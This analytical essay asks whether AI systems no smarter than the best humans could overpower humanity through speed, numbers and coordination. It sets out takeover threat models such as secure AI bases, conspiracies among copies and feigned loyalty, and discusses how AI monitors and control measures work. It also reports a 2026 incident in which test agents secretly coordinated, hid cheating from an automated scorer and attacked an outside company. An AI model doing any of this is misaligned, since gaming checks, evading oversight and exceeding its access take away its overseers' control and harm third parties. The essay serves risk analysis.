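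Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A year later, in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a podcast interview, he claimed that one can make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming that it never becomes smarter than a human. His reasoning comes to four premises:

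1. Labour: the AIs can do about as much skilled work as the people who would oppose them, or can soon reach that level.
2. Action: they can turn this work into money, weapons, territory and influence, although they have no bodies.
3. Unity: enough of them work together towards the same end.
4. Timing: humans do not stop them before they are safe from being switched off.

Karnofsky argues for labour, action and timing, but assumes unity. He asks readers to imagine that humans "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and leaves the question of why AIs would want this to other essays.

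Speed and numbers help with the four premises to very different degrees.

| Premise | What speed adds | What numbers add | Does any AI have to think better than the best humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Ten years of connected work on a problem in one year | Most of the total | No |
| Action | Quicker planning, but little for building things | Many schemes and many human contacts at once | No, though a better mind might find a plan with fewer steps |
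| Unity | Time to confer before humans respond | Nothing, and each extra member might defect | No, though better minds might find it easier to know whom to trust |
| Timing | Ten subjective days for every day that humans deliberate | Copies in many places | Perhaps, if the humans have equally fast AIs on their side |

### Enough skilled labour

Karnofsky expects his several hundred million copies to multiply until they have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. The standard population starts much smaller. It does the work of ten million people, about a thirtieth of his figure and an 800th of humanity's total thinking. If it grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate that Li found for the industry's capacity to run agents, it would catch up with humanity in

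ln(800) / ln(4.6) ≈ 4.4 years

This assumes that the growth continues and that people go on making the chips.

Even AIs as numerous as humans might not be able to overpower humanity. India and China each have about 1.4 billion people, and neither could conquer the world. Each faces billions of foreigners and several nuclear-armed states, as the AIs would. Most of a nation's people are also busy raising children, growing food and looking after each other, so few are available for any national project.

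But total headcount is a poor way to compare the two sides. Suppose one person in ten thousand is as good as the best specialists in some field. Humanity then has 800,000 such people and India has 140,000, while the standard population does the work of ten million. It outnumbers humanity's best by about twelve to one, even though it does only 1/800 as much thinking as humanity.

Which ratio matters depends on what decides the conflict. Codebreaking, weapons design and propaganda depend mostly on specialists, but holding a city requires a physical presence throughout it, which the AIs would initially lack. The comparison with India therefore does little to show that the AIs would lack skill, but it suggests that skilled labour alone does not win territory.

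The economy might also be unable to absorb so many workers. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million analysts would have to decide what each should do and who should check the results. If it used them to invent products instead, it would still need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers. Nobody would keep paying to run instances with nothing useful to do, so the population could grow much more slowly than the hardware allows.

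Copies could take over much of the management, but they could not speed up the trials, so a company might be able to use a million programmers or drone pilots long before it could use a million inventors. This makes it hard to believe in hundreds of millions of AI scientists within a year of the first one, but it is a weaker objection to the standard population. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could support 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

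### Acting without bodies

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Such a population could make money through trading and research, recruit people to act for it, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. People already do all of these things, so none requires more than human ability.

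The comparison with aliens leaves out that the AIs would run in our data centres. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run each AI, the standard population needs 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. An Nvidia H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> at best, so the population would need a million of them and draw roughly 1.4 gigawatts with cooling, which is more than most nuclear reactors produce. At the lowest of the GPT-5 figures, 33,000 chips and 46 megawatts would be enough. Chips rarely run at full capacity, so the real numbers would be several times higher. In either case, the AIs would run in large buildings at known addresses, where people could cut the power.

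Cold Takes takes seriously the possibility that a large population of human-level AIs could overpower humanity. The AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories that no one could shut down. Human allies might buy the property and own it on paper. The AIs might also stay on a company's servers and appear to be doing the company's work, or make a deal with a government. Once the AIs could defend such a site, states might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People might also not know for a long time how dangerous the site was.

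Rivalry between governments could give misaligned AIs a secure base that they would otherwise have to set up themselves. A state that sees AI as vital to its security will want to run it in guarded sites that have their own power supply, are built to survive an attack and are closed to outsiders.

Every step here is plausible, but the plan needs all of them. If it has six steps and each has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan has only a 26% chance of going unnoticed. More instances would not improve the odds by making more attempts, because the first failure would put people on their guard. Karnofsky offers his scenarios as illustrations and puts more weight on the general point that a large, capable and coordinated population would find some way to overpower humanity. That is reasonable, but it makes the action premise hard to test, since showing that one route is blocked leaves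 the others open.

Karnofsky thinks running only a few human-level AIs would be no safer, because the unused chips would still exist. He describes the situation in the words of Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One instance that got free could rent computing power, copy itself and earn the money to rent more. In this scenario, the AIs would become numerous only after a single instance had done the hardest part alone.

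Even after winning, the AIs would depend on people for years. Chips fail, and replacing them takes mines, chemical plants, power stations and lorries, which today's robots cannot run by themselves. This gives the AIs a good reason not to begin by killing everyone. But humanity could permanently lose power without being killed, and conquerors have often kept the conquered at work. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said it was really unclear whether victorious AIs would kill everyone, since leaving people a nice life on Earth might take very little of the AIs' resources. Human workers could refuse to cooperate until the AIs had robots to replace them.

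### A few hundred Spaniards

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show that a small force of ordinary human minds can overpower a population of millions. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had about forty thousand soldiers nearby when Francisco Pizarro's men ambushed and captured him. They collected a huge ransom in gold but still executed him in 1533. They allied with local peoples and took the Inca capital, Cuzco, the same year. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists historians' explanations for this victory and Hernán Cortés's over the Aztecs, including the conquistadors' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within the two empires.

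If the Spanish conquest is a good precedent for AI, the labour premise is stronger than it needs to be. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they conquered and were vastly outnumbered. They overcame this by capturing leaders and getting some of the local people to fight the others. AIs that recruited human allies would be using a similar strategy.

Disease complicates the comparison. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521 and badly weakened its army as Cortés was trying to take the city. AIs would not bring an epidemic by accident, though they might try to create one. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque did seize important ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without help from disease, but these were trading posts, and taking them was a much smaller feat than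 conquering a civilisation.

The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded, so a fair estimate of how often small forces win would also have to include failed expeditions. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them are known to have survived.

A more important difference is that Cortés and Pizarro arrived with steel, guns and horses that their opponents had never faced, and had ships and reinforcements to support them. AIs limited to human ability would start with the same technology as everyone else. They could try to gain a lead through faster research, but many of their experiments would take as long as anyone else's. The conquests are therefore much better evidence that an attacker can exploit a divided opponent than that it can win without better weapons.

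The invaders were not united either. Cortés had to break off his campaign in 1520 to fight a Spanish force led by the same Narváez, who had come to arrest him. He then persuaded most of Narváez's men to join him. Pizarro's followers fought a civil war over the spoils. An attacking side apparently needs to cooperate only well enough and long enough to win.

### Acting together

The premise that the AIs would stay united is the least certain of the four. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that once developers have trained one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, they can easily copy it. He argues that the resulting "collective AGI" could achieve much more than any of its members as they learn from one another. On this account, the group could be dangerous even if no single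 member is very dangerous.

How well the members cooperate depends partly on developers' choices. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives*, also from 2020, describes a possible trade-off during training between making individual AIs more intelligent and running more copies to teach them to cooperate on a larger scale. Developers could also encourage or discourage the AIs from communicating in depth. Ngo suggests that collective AGIs might be safer, because developers can deploy them in more constrained ways. For instance, a developer could give each copy a narrow job and only the information it needs. But a population that cooperates badly is less useful, so commercial pressure will tend to favour cooperation. In two of three simulated scenarios, the agents that General Reasoning trained to work in teams largely stopped reporting concerns to outsiders.

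The usual argument that copies of an AI would unite is that they have the same parameters and so probably the same goals. Whether those goals would unite them depends on what the goals refer to. Copies that all want malaria cured want the same outcome, but if each copy wants its own task to succeed, a million copies with the same psychology have a million different aims. Copies that work for rival companies would often have orders to defeat each other.

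The AIs would also have trouble knowing whom to trust. Karnofsky gives email as one example of how AIs might coordinate, but an instance that receives an invitation to rebel cannot easily tell whether a rebel or a security team sent it. If AIs had a reliable way to prove their real intentions to each other, developers might be able to use it too, which could make AI easier to oversee. Companies will also use AI to watch their AIs, and it may do this well.

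A conspiracy has to survive its own members as well. Suppose that *n* instances know of a plot and each independently reports it with probability *q*. Then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each instance has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the plot, a plot among a thousand instances has a 99% chance of staying secret. A plot among a million has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The AIs could keep the group small, but then they would lose the advantage of numbers until they asked the others to join.

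Copies do not decide independently, however. If they all reason in much the same way, either many of them will report the plot or none will, so keeping it secret does not get much harder as the group grows. The shared blind spots that make a million copies poor at pooling judgements would also help them keep a secret. Their similarity helps their overseers too, because a test that exposes one copy may expose them all, unless the copies recognise the test and behave well during it.

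### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

A hacking test that OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether AIs would act together. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

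Many of the agents' tasks were impossible by mistake, so the agents had a common interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They divided up the work of finding out how. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

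This is evidence that AI instances can cooperate without being told to. OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and tried to keep them apart, but hundreds of them still organised themselves within days and made sacrifices for the group. Together they did things that none of them could have done alone.

The 700 out of 1,200 is harder to interpret as a rate. The share among agents with a real chance to join may have been well above 58%, because by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of those then active on their main message board were taking part. The 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the rest presumably never found the others. At least one agent that did find them refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

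The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents under investigation worked hard to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were trying to pass a test, and nothing in this account suggests they were trying to take power from anyone.

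Agents can also act against each other. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues found both cheating and whistleblowing in swarms of AI agents working together on research.

Neither case settles how a far larger population would behave. The agents in July shared one problem, so a solution any of them found could help the rest. A million instances spread across many companies would have unrelated tasks, and a trick that helped one usually wouldn't help the others. They would also include more potential informers, though a report is only useful if somebody reads and believes it. On the other hand, more able agents might be better at judging whom to trust, and developers will probably train them to cooperate more.

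Overthrowing humanity is also a much larger step than breaking into a company to find out how a test works, so agents that would readily do the break-in might refuse to take part in a takeover. But they might never face that choice, because each would see only a small, harmless-looking part of the plan.

### Stopping them in time

Even if a million instances at one company united, everyone else would still have AI of about the same ability and could use it for defence. In his essay, Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would help. He argues that if AIs everywhere have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, it doesn't matter how many companies and governments own them, only how many AIs there are and what resources they have compared with humans. But in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he describes a good outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and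 keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals.

Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about how many AIs stay loyal. If nine tenths do, the human side has nine times the rebels' labour as well as the armies, the factories and the off switches. It has almost nothing if those nine tenths are only feigning loyalty until a signal to rebel. Under the cap, the contest therefore depends mainly on how many AIs take each side.

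A superintelligence far more capable than any human might defeat ten million loyal human-level AIs, as a leading chess program would beat any committee of grandmasters. People who expect AI to stay at human level have more reason to hope that trustworthy AIs could contain untrustworthy ones, provided they can tell which is which. Using defenders from a different developer would help, since copies of the rebels' own model might share their goals. But developers who train their models in similar ways may produce similar faults.

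AIs with only human-level ability could still have an advantage in a conflict, because an attacker can choose when to strike and needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. Humans also make decisions slowly. If a government takes a week to decide whether to shut down the AIs that run its banks and hospitals, the standard population gets ten subjective weeks to prepare. The government could avoid the delay by letting its own AIs decide, but humans would then have given up control over shutting AIs down.

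An early warning would give people more time. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in revolutions start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Until then, the AIs would have good reason to behave well and let their numbers grow. Humans would have a stronger reason to unite than the two sides of a civil war do, since nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover. But humans have often failed to act together on global problems, and the warning signs might be ambiguous.

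There was an early sign of the July attack about two months beforehand, whether or not anyone understood what it meant. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

Developers could also limit how long any instance has to plot. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay disputing the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a collective of emulated human brains that could beat people at most games of wits through speed and numbers alone. The essay argues that copies of reasonable, benevolent people would probably not kill everyone. They could guard against drift in their values by agreeing to switch off every copy after twenty subjective years and to run most copies for less than one. In the standard population, those limits would be two calendar years and about five weeks.

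Short lives would prevent an instance from changing slowly over a long career, but they might not prevent a long plot, because a project can outlast the instances that began it if they can leave notes. In July, the agent that started the main message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent became the coordinator.

Humanity's defenders could also use fast copies, and they could start before any conflict. Karnofsky hopes that human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research within a few months. Counting only labour, the standard population could do a thousand person-years of this research in under an hour, but much of it is serial or needs experiments. Karnofsky says there is "a lot to hate" about this plan, because AIs that nobody yet trusts would be doing the work of making AI trustworthy. Such research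 is also hard to check, so a misaligned population could hand over convincing work that left its own goals unchanged.

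## What a cap on ability rules out, and whether it would last

The phrase "no smarter than the best humans" sounds like a single limit, but someone who uses it could have any of four in mind:

- A cap on quality means that no instance thinks better than the best human specialists.
- A cap on speed means that no instance thinks faster than a person.
- A cap on numbers means that only so many instances run at once.
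- A cap on total achievement means that all the instances together can do no more than the strongest human organisations could do in the same time.

The table shows which forms of superintelligence each cap alone permits, and what remains of the risk argument if quality is also capped.

| Cap | Superintelligence it permits by itself | What remains of the risk argument if quality has a cap too |
|---|---|---|
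| Quality | Speed, and perhaps collective | Nearly all of it, since the AIs could win by being faster or more numerous |
| Speed | Quality, and perhaps collective | The AIs could outnumber humanity's specialists but would have no extra time to plan |
| Numbers | Quality and speed | A few fast experts, who would probably have to break the cap by copying themselves |
| Total achievement | At most a fast mind too weak to outdo a large organisation | Only routes to power that don't depend on superior ability |

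People who agree to discuss AI "no smarter than the best humans" have usually agreed only to a cap on quality. The standard population stays within that cap, and so would a population a thousand times as large or as fast. The capped-capability version therefore rules out less than it seems to, because anyone making the argument can compensate for the loss of quality superintelligence by assuming more speed or more instances.

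Capping only speed or only numbers leaves a similar gap. Ten million instances at human speed would do as much work as the standard population, and so would a thousand instances at ten thousand times human speed.

A cap on total achievement makes the two versions different, but it also removes the main reason to think the AIs would win. No existing large organisation could overpower everyone else, so an AI system no stronger than those organisations would need some other advantage. A government might put it in charge of weapons or the power grid, or human factions might fight on its side, as local peoples did for Cortés. Similar systems at many companies might also share a fault and turn on people at the same time. Their combined strength could then exceed the cap even if every company had kept its own system below it.

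### What a cap on quality still changes

A cap on quality alone would still make AI easier to control in some ways, because human experts could follow any single piece of the AIs' reasoning, given enough time. Developers now train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this method breaks down completely once people aren't smart enough to understand what the AI proposes. Under the cap, nobody would have to approve a plan that was beyond human understanding.

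People could still run out of time to check the work. If 10,000 experts could each check a piece of work in a tenth of the time it took to produce, they would get through only 1% of the standard population's output. Some plans would also need a committee to check them, because each instance matches the best specialists in every field and no person does. A single instance could write a plan that depended on virology, contract law and chip design.

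The cap would also let developers use AI checkers that are as able as the AIs they check. A checker has a fair chance of spotting a flaw hidden by an equal, but a much more able AI might hide one that no checker could find. Using several checkers would help much more if their blind spots were unrelated. If each checker misses one act of sabotage in ten, three with unrelated blind spots would all miss only one in a thousand, while three with identical blind spots would still miss one in ten.

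Anthropic already relies on AI to do most of its checking. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor examines every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human, so people depend on the automated systems to choose the right ones.

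Limits on computing power would also be more effective under the cap. A capped population's labour depends on how many chips it has, so removing nine tenths of them would cut its work by about nine tenths. But a mind above the cap might need very little hardware. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that chess programs easily beat people "even running on a laptop".

But a fixed limit on chips would weaken over time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run an AI of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, the chips that first ran a million instances could run 243 million of the same ability.

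### Whether better thinking decides the outcome

In its essay, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both reviewed, MIRI argues that the main danger is that AI progress doesn't stop at human ability. It argues that people are far from the best possible scientists. We are bad at mental arithmetic, for example, and the width of the birth canal limited how large our brains could grow. Developers face no such limit with an AI, and can sometimes enlarge it by adding more chips.

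MIRI also expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. In about a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the best. MIRI claims that AI usually surpasses people by a wide margin as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. If so, a population of AIs would remain at human level only very briefly, if at all.

That claim is too strong. A chess program beat an amateur in a tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later. Language models also produced mediocre essays and buggy code for years. Several years with AI at roughly human level would give people time to study it and use it for defence. That would not make them safe, but it would be very different from the sudden arrival of a superior opponent.

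MIRI's case that AI could win does not depend on AI thinking better than humans do. As a "minimum floor" for superintelligence, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Each scientist would do almost two hundred years of thinking a week. A million of them would do ten billion person-years of thinking a year, more than all of humanity. MIRI expects them to win because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one.

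MIRI accepts that slow experiments would hold these scientists back, but thinks they would work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are so expensive. They might also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments with these can be much faster than experiments on a human scale.

MIRI's minimum case keeps every member of this nation within the cap on quality but gives them an enormous speed advantage. MIRI adds that digital minds should also be able to think better than people. The standard population is a thousand times slower, so it would need about 19 years to do as much serial thinking as MIRI's nation does in a week.

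Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous without thinking better than people or running at extreme speed, because the AIs in his scenarios gain power only by doing things that people already do. This makes his argument easier to believe than one that relies on abilities nobody has seen. He doesn't claim that AI will stay at human level.

So both sides think AI could defeat humanity without out-thinking its best people. They differ over how long a human-level period would last and what people could do in that time. Karnofsky hopes that human-level AIs could help make later systems safe. MIRI considers it unsound to use AIs with uncertain goals to align a superintelligence, and wants governments to stop anyone from building one. Karnofsky's hope has a chance if AI stays at human level for years, but almost none if the period lasts only a few weeks.

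### How a capped population could build a better mind

*Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's distinction between a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach, which is what it can bring about by first building another form of superintelligence. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence have different direct reaches because each is good at different tasks. He argues that their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually produce the others. So a population of AIs that could never out-think the best humans might still design one that can.

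A population needs some minimum ability before speed and numbers give it any indirect reach, meaning that it can build minds more capable than its own. Vinge's sped-up dog would not design a smarter mind even in a thousand years. Top-human-level instances probably have enough ability, since ordinary human researchers have already built programs that play chess and Go far better than they do. Designing a mind that is better at everything would be harder, but it would be the same kind of work.

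In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make the most detailed case that AI could do this work quickly. They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips never grows, so all further progress has to come from software, including better training methods, data and tools. They expect the AI researchers to soon do as much thinking as millions of top human researchers. But the first ones might be far less productive. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

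As an example of the feedback, suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the computing power needed to run an AI. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. Progress is slowing down if the next halving takes six papers, which the pair would need three months to write, and speeding up if it takes three, which they would finish in a month and a half. The AIs in this example become more numerous but never more able, so a cap on quality would not prevent the feedback.

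Eth and Davidson then allow for better AIs as well as cheaper ones. They say that software has doubled when it adds as much to research as running twice as many AIs would. They use *r* for the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. One doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so

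time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The next table uses their illustrative assumption that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for five doublings, a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | about two and a half years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 10 months |
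| 1 | the same time | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | about 12 weeks |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | about 10 weeks |

Eth and Davidson base their estimate of *r* mostly on Epoch AI's comparisons of how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The central estimates of *r* from these comparisons are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After raising these estimates to account for improvements the studies miss, they guess that *r* is between 1 and 4.

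A developer could use a 32-fold improvement in software to run 32 times as many instances of the same quality. It could also use more efficient training to build a larger and more able model, as companies do now. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement. Eth and Davidson estimate that a person's brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the first thirty years of life. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as many, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could learn far more from the same computation.

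### Scarce experiments and harder ideas

AIs that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, while the other 90% went into experiments. A million extra AI researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

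Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2 in response to this objection, which leaves it unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down. They also give reasons why the shortage might be manageable. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design experiments better and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

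However, the most useful experiments may have to get larger as the models do. Tests on a model the size of GPT-3 might reveal little about a model many generations later. Past progress may also have come partly from finding the easiest ideas at each new scale of computing, and a fixed stock of chips would prevent further increases in scale.

Training new models could also cause delays, because each run can take months. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. Shortening the runs uses up some of the gains in efficiency, so Eth and Davidson expect training to delay a rapid acceleration more than prevent it.

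A more serious worry is that ideas get harder to find. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists had probably grown. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Another commenter doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

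If adding scientists achieves nothing, the standard population's indirect reach would be largely theoretical. But the estimates of *r* already account for ideas getting harder to find, since they measure how much more research each improvement took. In AI, unlike in most of science, improvements have come roughly as fast as research effort has grown, or faster. Whether this would continue beyond human level is uncertain.

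### What the figures from 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues treat the feedback as a chain of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research is roughly Eth and Davidson's *r*. It equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and neither is known precisely. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, leaving aside small models, where progress may be slower. If research effort triples each year, the return is about 0.8 at the low end and about 2.1 at the high end.

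The middle factor helps explain why feedback can be too weak today even if *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research, while today's AI does only some of it. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point is about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the 9% has been rising.

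Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 also show AI's part in research growing quickly. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The figures are not independent, because the company based them on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work.

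In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Amdahl's law shows how both findings can be true. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74%, making progress only about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude led 50% of the work, progress would be twice as fast, and at 90% it would be ten times as fast. The share of work that AI leads could therefore rise for a long time with modest effects, and then have large effects within a few months.

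The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI tries to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But anyone can check whether reproduced results match the paper, while choosing which new experiment should get a month on scarce chips requires research taste.

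Feedback could also stop after a brief spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computation, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would only halve. They add that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. The cap on quality would then fail first in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and last longer in strategy and persuasion.

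### Who would keep the cap in place

A self-sustaining acceleration would break the cap quickly, but the cap could fail without one. In the table above, software improves 32-fold in about two and a half years even when *r* is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Developers could also make AI more able without using AIs as researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together increase AI's effective computing power about tenfold each year, and they list plain scaling as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

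The cap would last on its own only if something made progress unusually hard right at the level of the best humans. A shortage of good data might do this, since people wrote most of what models learn from. But game-playing programs have surpassed people by learning from their own games, and nobody has shown that the same is impossible in other fields.

Unless something else kept AI at human level, people would have to hold it there deliberately, and a company that stopped alone would lose its place to a rival. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's call for a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. Political support is uncertain. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump dismissed fears about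 AI as "a hoax" after Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown.

Most proposed rules track chips, because chips are easy to count. Counting them would help enforce a cap on numbers or speed, but Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make computing power a poor guide to what the leading companies' AI can do. Inspectors would also have to test the models that companies use internally and find out what research their AIs are doing.

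Misaligned AIs might have reason to leave the cap in place, because a better mind might not share their goals. People face the same problem in building AI now. The misaligned AIs could decide to wait until they knew how to control a better mind. But AIs that obeyed their developers would not have this reason to wait, and would build the better mind if told to.
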